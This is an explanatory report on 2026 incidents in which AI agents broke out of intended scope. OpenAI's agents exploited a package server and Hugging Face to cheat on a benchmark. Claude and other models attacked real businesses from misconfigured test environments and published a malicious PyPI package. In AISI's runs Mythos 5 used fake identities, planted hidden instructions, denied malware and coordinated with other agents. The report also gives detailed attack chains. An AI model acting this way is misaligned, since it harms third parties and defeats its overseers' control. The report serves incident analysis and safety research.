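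Tools that check other software for flaws are dependencies too. Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security, examines packages and container images for known vulnerabilities. Fixed Intel's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* reports that CISA added Trivy to its catalogue of exploited flaws in 2026 because somebody had put malicious code into it. Development teams commonly run such scanners automatically with every build, on machines that hold source code and credentials. A compromised scanner is therefore better placed to do harm than most compromised packages, and it has more chances to do so when a team scans more often.

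The agents at OpenAI tried a version of this attack on the company's own package server. Besides packages, the server kept copies of container images, which are templates containing the files and programs a container starts with. Starting on 9 July, agents exploited a zero-day flaw that made the server fetch an image they had put in an outside account and store it under the name of a trusted one.

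The trusted image belonged to CyberGym, another set of security tests. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to make their assigned target machine start from their own image, which would have given them control of it and let them finish the task. They apparently had no wider aim. But the server would have sent the false image to any run that requested the real one, and the container would have executed it automatically.

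OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked and found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran the false image. The agents gained administrator control of the same server four days later, which makes its records weaker evidence. But a workload that used the false image should also have left traces on its own host, and OpenAI reports none.

JFrog fixed this flaw on 12 August, 34 days after the agents began using it, and rated it medium. One reason for such a rating is that an attacker must be logged in. That requirement keeps strangers out, but it does much less to stop an agent inside a network where agents are meant to use the server. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 27 August. Bissett notes that the only explanation of its exploitation in the public record is a reference to OpenAI's report, so the listing may reflect what happened at OpenAI rather than attacks by criminals.

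### Pinning, signing and provenance

The simplest protection against a bad new version of a package is to pin the package, which means telling the installer to use one exact release until someone decides otherwise. A pin can be a version number or a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the contents of the file. A hash protects better here because a version number is only a name, and the agents at OpenAI attacked the link between a name and its contents. If the test machines had asked for the CyberGym image by its hash, their software should have rejected the substitute.

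Pinning doesn't protect a team if the pinned version was already malicious, and it also keeps old flaws in place. A company that waits a week before accepting any new release will avoid most malicious packages that registries remove within hours, but the same wait for Artifactory would have left its server exposed throughout the surge of early September. It is probably sensible to have a slow rule for ordinary updates to public packages and a fast one for security fixes to anything an attacker can reach. Whoever controls a package could still use the fast rule to deliver a malicious release by labeling it a security fix.

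A digital signature lets a user check who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A signature check would also have exposed the false image if the machines had required a signature from CyberGym's makers. Signatures don't protect users if an attacker has copied the publisher's key or broken into a build system that automatically signs its output.

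The value of a signature also depends on who made it. In July JFrog added a feature that signs the packages in one kind of cache, so that users can confirm the packages came from their Artifactory server unaltered. If an attacker has already got the wrong package into the cache, the server may sign that one too. A signature is also useful only if the receiving software checks it properly, which OpenAI's package server failed to do in June. JFrog's July notes describe a more ordinary problem: Artifactory dropped the signatures of some cached JavaScript packages, so installations failed. Refusing to install was the safe response, but programmers who see enough of these failures are tempted to turn the check off.

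Provenance records, which are usually signed, identify the source code a package came from and the system that built it. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and uploads a package from a private laptop, the package will lack a record from the project's normal build system, and users who require one will reject it. But if the attacker adds malicious code to the project's source, the normal system will build it and produce an accurate record. The records can also be wrong. One of the flaws that JFrog fixed in August allowed some users to create misleading information about how a release had been approved.

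Pinning, signing and provenance help to establish that a piece of software is the one its maker meant to release, but they do not detect the maker's own mistakes. JFrog itself made every flawed version of Artifactory, so a customer could have checked each one's fingerprint, signature and build history and found nothing wrong.

### Outside services and the Cathedral intrusion

Companies that rent software over the internet usually give it access to some of their data, and often connect it to other services so that, for example, a sales program can read the calendar. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into Anthropic's internal systems through this kind of software. It reported the intrusion through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's disbanded cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a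 few months earlier to do cybersecurity work, largely for the government.

Cathedral and Anthropic agree on the outline of what happened. Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then targeted business products that Anthropic and many other companies use, and their AI agents got in within 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Cathedral concluded that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations.

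Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it more narrowly. It said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

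The dispute is mostly about how serious the consequences were and how Cathedral behaved. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as is usual in the industry. Outsiders can't settle this without the records of what the agents did. Each company also has an interest in its own version, because Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

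Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems remains an acute problem across the industry, and that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better. Anthropic's own statement, that its monitoring caught "some" of the activity, is consistent with his assessment and leaves open how much the monitoring missed.

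Anthropic could not correct the suppliers' code, so after the discovery it switched off the affected services and restored them once the suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps. Cathedral also notified the suppliers, whose names neither side has published. A customer can apply least privilege to suppliers as well as to runs, by limiting beforehand what each service may read and which other systems it may contact. A flaw in a sales program would then expose sales records but not the company's internal conversations.

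The intrusion left the weights untouched, and no model got out. To Anthropic's credit, several days of direct attack failed, and the stolen access did not lead to the most valuable systems. The intrusion still matters for containment because business data can help someone reach a model by another route. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that gained access to a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its online location. The group had learned how Anthropic named its earlier models from a breach at Mercor, an outside company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. Staff readily mention details like a naming scheme in chat messages, and few companies would think to classify them as secret.

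## Configuration errors: tests connected to the internet by mistake

Irregular, an outside evaluator based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated company networks that AI developers use to measure how well their models can attack computers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations' systems from inside these simulations. The simulations were connected to the internet, though the developers believed they were not, so the models did not need a zero-day flaw to reach it.

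### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and searched the records of 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's environments. Anthropic had told the model in every prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and had set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither company knew about the connection.

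The models got online in different ways. One container had a direct connection. Claude Mythos 5 came across credentials that let it out of its simulation, and an internal research model sent its traffic through the simulated target machines, which had their own internet access. A test of the container's own connection would have caught only the direct connection.

The most serious damage came from a name collision, where a name invented for a test also belongs to a real organisation. Irregular's scenario required Claude Opus 4.7 to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the user's name. It then searched more widely for anything belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded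 the email addresses of the business's users, read their data and chat histories, and deleted an account. Three other runs attacked the same business. Across the four runs, the model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real. In one run, it counted 433 users, called them real, and kept trying to work out which one was the flag. It assumed the business was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

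Mythos 5 caused its incident by publishing a Python package. Inside the simulation, it read instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model planned to register the package's name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the simulated staff to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, but the model carried it out on the real PyPI.

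Registering with PyPI took most of the run's 1,881 actions. The model needed an email address, and it first tried to get a phone number to sign up for one. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

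Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the real organisations vouching for the websites' identities, and partly because the systems' calendars showed 2026. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted characters. It was preparing another malicious package when it ran out of time.

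The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through the test because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the machine and reached the internet. After long deliberation, it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets, assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants' tests, and broke into one company's application with basic techniques, such as reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. It downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Eventually it noticed that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

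In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. Anthropic later replayed the run many times from the moment of recognition, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original stop may therefore have been luck. Six runs, four of them by the same model in the same scenario, were also weak evidence of a trend.

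### The incident of January 2026

The July search missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times.

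Between these attempts, it found the same way out that the research model used months later. It got into a third party's machine, found a password in a file there and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its allowance of text.

Anthropic missed this case because it had used AI agents to find the relevant records quickly, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling records for METR, which is reviewing the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same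 four incidents and no others as serious.

The wider search makes it unlikely that many similar cases remain undiscovered. However, it relied on a Claude model to recognise harm in the transcripts, which is difficult when the model under test has described its target as part of a game. The fault also persisted after the January case, since the path one model had used then was still open when another model looked for it.

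### One evaluator's setting, several developers

OpenAI and Meta had similar cases. According to OpenAI (2026), its models were told they had no internet access during a capture-the-flag test at Irregular, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic vulnerability, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular has found no impact beyond the site's own data. OpenAI does not name the model.

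Meta published less, but promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access and said that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the model also altered the company's internal environment.

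These cases appear to have the same origin. Irregular confirmed to Griffin and Metz that Meta's incident involved the environment problem Anthropic had disclosed, and a person familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI's models were taking the same test as Anthropic's.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the name collision happened. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from a production database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They usually check that such names are unused, but the check missed a little-known real domain with that name. The models received the target's name and internal addresses. They stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but targeted the real domain in a handful. In one of those, the model moved on to another site with a similar name and collected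 credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario. This fits the name collision and probably the cases at OpenAI and Meta, but it doesn't fit everything Anthropic found. The package, the scan of 9,000 targets and the January break-in all came from scenarios other than the one with the colliding name. Anthropic's later and much more detailed account suggests that the basic fault was unintended internet access in several of Irregular's scenarios. The badly chosen name determined who was harmed in one of them.

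An evaluator can build a scenario once and run it for many customers, so one wrong setting exposes all of them, and no single customer is well placed to notice. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that ran 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of finding even one case in its records. Across three developers of that size, the chance of at least one case would be about 78%, but only the evaluator can see all three. A developer that found nothing wrong in its own records could therefore still be using a faulty test.

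The business's name exposed it to all of these customers' models at once. Inside its systems, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them.

Irregular says it did not notice sooner because a round of testing typically has to finish within 48 to 72 hours and the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Most monitoring tools also flag a model's legitimate attacks on its simulated target, which made attacks on real systems hard to pick out. These reasons explain well why reading the logs failed, but Irregular could have simply checked for outside connections, since any such connection is wrong in a test that is supposed to be offline, whatever the model is doing with it. Anthropic accepts that carefully validating every internet path before the tests began would have helped.

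People keep registering new domains, so checking names more often would also help, and Irregular now plans to repeat its checks. But repeated checks would not have prevented the PyPI incident. The package name would have passed any collision check because nobody owned it, which is also why Mythos 5 could register it.

Developers cannot leave all of this to the evaluator. Anthropic accepted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Meta attributed the error to Irregular in its statement. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's own sandboxing, detection of unusual activity and rules for approving reduced safeguards were adequate.

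### A connection left open on purpose

The UK institute AISI had a case in July 2026 that looks similar but had a different cause. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. They worked inside virtual machines, with the developers' classifiers off. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

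In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent events. Drawing on AISI's technical report, Willison describes how this agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its scenario. It found a real project and apparently mistook it for part of the task, so a model again targeted a real victim that resembled something in its fictional scenario.

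The agent proposed a malicious code change to the project, then created fake identities and used them to email the maintainers and press for the change to be accepted. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might read the project's pages. When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and had one of its fake identities vouch for the code, planning the timing so that the support would look independent. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

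Agents in separate runs also helped one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Anthropic had been somewhat reassured to find neither cooperation nor concealment in its own four incidents, but Mythos 5 showed both in AISI's test.

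AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access with no barrier in between, and the network was set up as planned. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems. This was therefore neither an escape nor a network misconfiguration.

This test is one of those whose design permitted more than its makers realised. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI's statement, the prompt identified those networks and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. The prompt therefore stated the limit only partly, and no technical control enforced it. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

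One real misconfiguration did contribute in a number of runs, where an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The error gave agents a reason to look elsewhere, but it did not give them their internet connection. AISI points out that it also does not explain all of the misbehavior, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

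Models took unsanctioned action in about 8% of AISI's runs, hundreds of times more often than in Irregular's, where the rate was less than 1 in 10,000. The tests differed in many ways, including the models and the difficulty of the tasks. Still, Irregular's rate mostly measures how rarely models strayed outside a test when they had been told they had no internet access. It is little evidence of how a model behaves once it knows it is online.

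### Operational failure or fault in the models

On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a test, and a model is aligned if it acts as its developer intends. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been given a false description of their situation and had believed it, arguably reasonably. On 31 August, it gave up that position and described a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

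There is a good case for the operational view:

1. Without the connection, nothing would have happened. Anthropic still believes this about its own incidents.
2. The task was to attack a company, the prompts set no limits, and they contained a false statement about the internet.
3. The models stuck to the task. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of any goal beyond the flag.
4. The break-ins were easy. Irregular writes that the domain lacked common security practices and that most frontier models could have exploited it, so the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour.

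Willison takes a similar view of AISI's test. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that internet access was open and the classifiers were off.

The fourth point, about weak security, explains how Opus 4.7 could delete a stranger's account, but not why it went ahead after recognising that the users were real. The other points show that the operators made mistakes, which nobody disputes. Whether the models were also at fault depends on what they would have done with better information, which researchers can test.

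Anthropic first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign of bias, but part of it may be reasonable, because the model in the run had been told that everything was simulated and the fresh copies had not.

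A better test is to change what the model sees while leaving its original instructions in place. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

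AISI's researchers got a similar result from their own incident. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked every time, even after 16 additions.

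Six of the seven models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

Both groups also tried telling the models more directly. The table below shows the percentage of replays in which the model continued what it was doing. The last row is from Järviniemi and colleagues, and the others are from Anthropic.

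| Addition | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration record of a business several years old | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% |
| Signs that the network was real | Mythos 5 | about 45% | about 45% |
| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Mythos 5 | about 45% | 0% |
| A notice on the target that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 0% |
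| A reminder of the task's scope, just before the next step | Mythos 5 | 100% | 10% |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | 100% | 60% |
| A "DO NOT ATTACK" section in the summary | Mythos 5 | 100% | 12% |

Comparisons are safest within a row, because the rows measure different actions and the figures for Opus 4.7 include mild ones such as reading public pages. Even so, a prohibition usually had a large effect, while evidence about the world had almost none unless it was an unambiguous statement. The effect of a reminder faded within a few of the model's own turns.

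Both sides of the dispute can cite this. One sentence about scope in the prompt would probably have prevented many of the attacks, and leaving it out was an operational mistake. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase such limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. But a competent human tester who suspected that the target was a stranger's business would stop without a new instruction, and would not resume three steps later.

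Comparing models in the same setting also helps separate the two causes. If the setting were the only cause, all models should behave about equally badly in it. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so the absolute rates are probably too high. That provocation does not explain the differences between models as easily, and the differences are consistent with AISI's counts for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

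A weakness of all these experiments is that they take place in simulations. Whenever a model in Anthropic's test did severe harm, it had correctly reasoned that the systems or people involved were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still recommend counting misconduct by models that think they are in a simulation as important evidence, because some models also say this when they are not in one.

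The researchers have a stake in how these incidents are explained. AISI's own test design is the main alternative explanation for its incident, so a finding that blames the model is convenient for AISI. Anthropic first blamed a setting and later blamed its own product, and this change is more persuasive because it went against the company's interests. The evidence supports both causes. The open connection made the break-ins possible, and the models carried them out because they disregarded evidence and other people's interests.

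The two causes may also be harder to separate than the dispute implies. Several of the incidents began when a model could not finish its task. The research model's target had shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target and could not abort. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to give up and promised not to penalize the model for using it with good reason. In every replay that started when the model discovered its target was gone, it abandoned the task within four turns.

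Some training tasks also have no honest solution, and these can reward a model for cheating. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems including broken tasks and misconfigurations. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation and that reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour was therefore acceptable. These episodes were concentrated among computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 may have learned this reasoning from the flawed tasks, in which case the fault in the model also began as a configuration error, but Anthropic has not established this. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and the company found no single root cause.

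## Hosting platforms that process files from strangers

Hugging Face processes files from any stranger who signs up, unlike the businesses that models broke into from Irregular's tests. When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers read it, convert it and show visitors a preview of the first rows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded datasets that caused these servers to disclose their own credentials, and less than a day later the agents controlled parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

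### How a data file can carry instructions

A dataset usually comes with a short description that lists its files, where they are and how to read them. The software that loads the dataset follows this description, so whoever writes the description decides, within limits, what the software does. Opening a stranger's spreadsheet similarly runs its formulas, which is harmless if they can only add up columns but dangerous if they can read other files on the computer.

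The agents found two flaws in how Hugging Face enforced such limits. The first was file disclosure. Some data formats allow a file to refer to contents stored elsewhere instead of including them. The agents' file referred to locations on the server processing it, and the server returned its private settings as if they were rows of the dataset. The second was template injection. A template is text with gaps that software fills by evaluating short expressions. The agents supplied an expression that amounted to a program, and the software ran it.

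Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described both flaws as ways to run code. The company corrected this in a later timeline, because in the first case the server only read files. Blocking every upload that contained code would therefore not have protected a platform's credentials.

Hugging Face had anticipated a related attack. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), the agents first tried to make the server fetch information from remote addresses, including an internal one that issues credentials. A list of permitted addresses blocked every attempt, but it did not apply to files on the server itself. Delinea, which sells credential-management tools, considers the file-disclosure flaw more instructive than the template flaw, which has had more attention.

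Chizhik (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Hacked* that both flaws were in features the company had built for convenience. Chizhik concludes that anyone who processes outside data is running other people's code and needs the same controls used on machines that automatically build and test software. This rule is useful because engineers already expect such machines to run unreviewed code, but may assume that a preview only reads data. Uploaded models need the same caution because some older model formats can run code as soon as a program loads them.

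A platform could avoid the problem by storing files without ever opening them. Users would then have to download a dataset to see what was in it, and the risk would move to their own computers, most of which are less well defended.

### From a preview to control of the clusters

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the platform. It confirmed that the accounts could upload files, then posted the credentials on the agents' message board. At 04:38 UTC the next morning, a dataset that exploited the file-disclosure flaw caused a worker, a program that processes datasets, to return its settings. The settings contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and these credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. According to OpenAI, an agent first ran a command on a worker at 16:07 that afternoon, using the template flaw. Agents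 eventually ran code on 41 workers.

A worker that makes previews needs to read one dataset and write out a few rows. Hugging Face's workers could do far more. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) observes that the agents rarely needed another software vulnerability after this point, because they could use credentials and permissions that the company had already granted. In Hugging Face's account, the main steps were these:

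1. The workers could contact the cloud provider's metadata service, where a server obtains its own temporary credentials. An agent on a worker could therefore act as the whole server.
2. Using the server's identity, the agents requested new credentials for the storage software in the cluster, a group of servers that Kubernetes manages together. These credentials were valid for 24 hours.
3. The storage software had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster. No admission control, which is a check on each new container before it starts, rejected containers with full access to their host. The agents created one, took control of its server and spread to eleven servers.
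4. They then read the cluster's stored secrets, including a single record that held 136 keys.
5. One of the keys belonged to a connector that manages access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential in many clusters, with full administrator rights. The agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

Another of the 136 keys was for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved devices reach internal systems over the internet. The agents used the key to enrol 181 devices of their own, according to Tailscale, the VPN's supplier. VPN access got them past the network restrictions around the company's source code, and on 13 July they downloaded four private repositories.

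The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI concludes from the incident that agents working together can attack "hardened production environments", but Hugging Face's own account gives little support for the word "hardened". The company admitted that it had misconfigured the connector. In passages of its timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it calls the individual weaknesses familiar and accepts that a capable human attacker could have exploited them. Delinea adds that most organisations have quietly accepted one or two weaknesses of the same kinds. Hugging Face's environment was probably fairly ordinary, so the incident is better evidence about typical companies than about exceptionally secure ones.

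The agents differed from a human attacker mainly in how much failure they could tolerate. Most of their actions achieved nothing, but they switched methods when something blocked them and kept returning to earlier leads. As with the package server, they found weaknesses that few people would have bothered to look for.

### Reconciling the two timelines

Hugging Face published its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's report. In the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company counts about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but OpenAI dates the agents' work against Hugging Face to 10–13 July and the compromise of its production systems to 11–13 July.

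The companies' dates are consistent, but they counted different periods. Hugging Face included the agents' preparations on an outside computer, which the agents took over on 9 July and used as a base. The company estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its own infrastructure. Just under 58 hours, or 2.4 days, passed between the first disclosure of a worker's settings and the last recorded action.

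The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They add up to 17,613, which matches the total on the replay page that accompanies Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*.

| Date | Actions recovered by Hugging Face | Main events according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over a customer's application on Modal |
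| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds 14 user credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Workers disclose credentials and run the agents' code |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents create containers in other clusters and download private benchmark files |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents download source code and try to change it |

About 28% of the actions therefore took place before the agents obtained anything from inside Hugging Face's servers. The total is a minimum because it covers only what investigators could recover.

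The accounts differ more over hours. Hugging Face reports that agents were running commands on the outside computer from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI gives 08:30. According to Delinea's reading of Hugging Face's timeline, an agent was inside a production container at 10:10 on 11 July, about six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed command on a worker. OpenAI's table often gives the first confirmed instance of an event, which may not be the first. Hugging Face had its own platform's logs and logs the agents left on the outside computer, so its times may be better for what happened on its servers. The choice of account hardly affects the conclusion about speed, because Hugging Face dates the agents' administrator rights to 22:43, 12 hours and 33 minutes after 10:10.

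The companies also describe the extent of the access differently. OpenAI confirms administrator-level access to one connected cluster, which it describes as read-only, and a container with full access to its host in another. Hugging Face found signs that the shared credential was used on most of the clusters that accepted it. OpenAI's account is later, but OpenAI was reconstructing events on another company's servers. Hugging Face's broader description is the safer basis for judging the danger of a shared credential.

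Some evidence comes from a security firm rather than from either company. The firm's sponsored article in SC Media, *Dead drops in public*, describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The firm's monitoring listed 544 objects there and retrieved 510. These cover only eight and a half hours from the afternoon of 11 July, but they include the period when the agents' access grew fastest. The files support the general account.

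### What the agents read and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to customers. The datasets' names and files suggested that they contained challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, which fits Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test. OpenAI reports that the private data included a 731 MB CyberGym file, which agents downloaded from a user's account. They also downloaded a separate 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. OpenAI adds that one agent running on GPT-5.6 copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

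The agents also got into an internal database used for processing datasets. They read it without changing it, and network records show no bulk copying. The only customer records they read were technical details of searches. They took much more from Hugging Face's own systems, including the source code, dozens of keys for outside services, and credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging service.

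Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models, datasets or applications. Its container images and published packages matched their expected fingerprints. Every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services was a trial run, which Fortune (2026) describes as simulating an action without performing it.

On 13 July the agents tried to change the company's software by modifying a private repository and proposing the change for inclusion. The proposal caused the company's automatic testing system to run something that sent a signal out over the network. The change never reached a release. A policy blocked malicious edits to the scripts that build the software, and trackr.live counts it among the few controls that worked. It worked because it checked what was about to run rather than relying on the proposal coming from a trusted account.

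The agents stole a signing key, which let them create identity tokens that Hugging Face's services accepted as genuine. According to Delinea, Hugging Face had seen the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own datasets. But OpenAI later reported that an agent had used one to download the 731 MB file from a user's account. OpenAI's report is probably right, because it is more recent and identifies the file. Hugging Face could easily have missed the download, since a forged token with a valid signature looks like any other token and leaves no record of being issued.

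The agents did modest damage given how much access they had, partly because of Hugging Face's controls but also because the agents were looking for the answers to a test. A criminal with the same access could have looked for a way to tamper with models that other people download, and might have tried harder to avoid being noticed.

### The customer's application on Modal

The outside computer that the agents used as a base belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power and runs its customers' code in isolated containers. The customer had published a CyberGym application for evaluating code, and anyone on the internet could submit code to it without logging in. Early on 9 July, agents used their message board to share instructions for exploiting the application. Later that day they gained administrator control inside its container.

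Modal itself was not breached. In Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the vulnerable code was the customer's and that Modal's platform and isolation had held, and OpenAI agrees.

At Hugging Face, control of one worker led to control of clusters, whereas at Modal, control of a container led no further into the platform. One likely reason is that Modal's whole business is running code it did not write, so it had to isolate each customer strongly, while Hugging Face's workers were supposed to be reading data. This case hardly tested Modal's isolation, though, because OpenAI describes no serious attempt to break out of the container. The agents already had the internet connection and the place to run programs that they needed.

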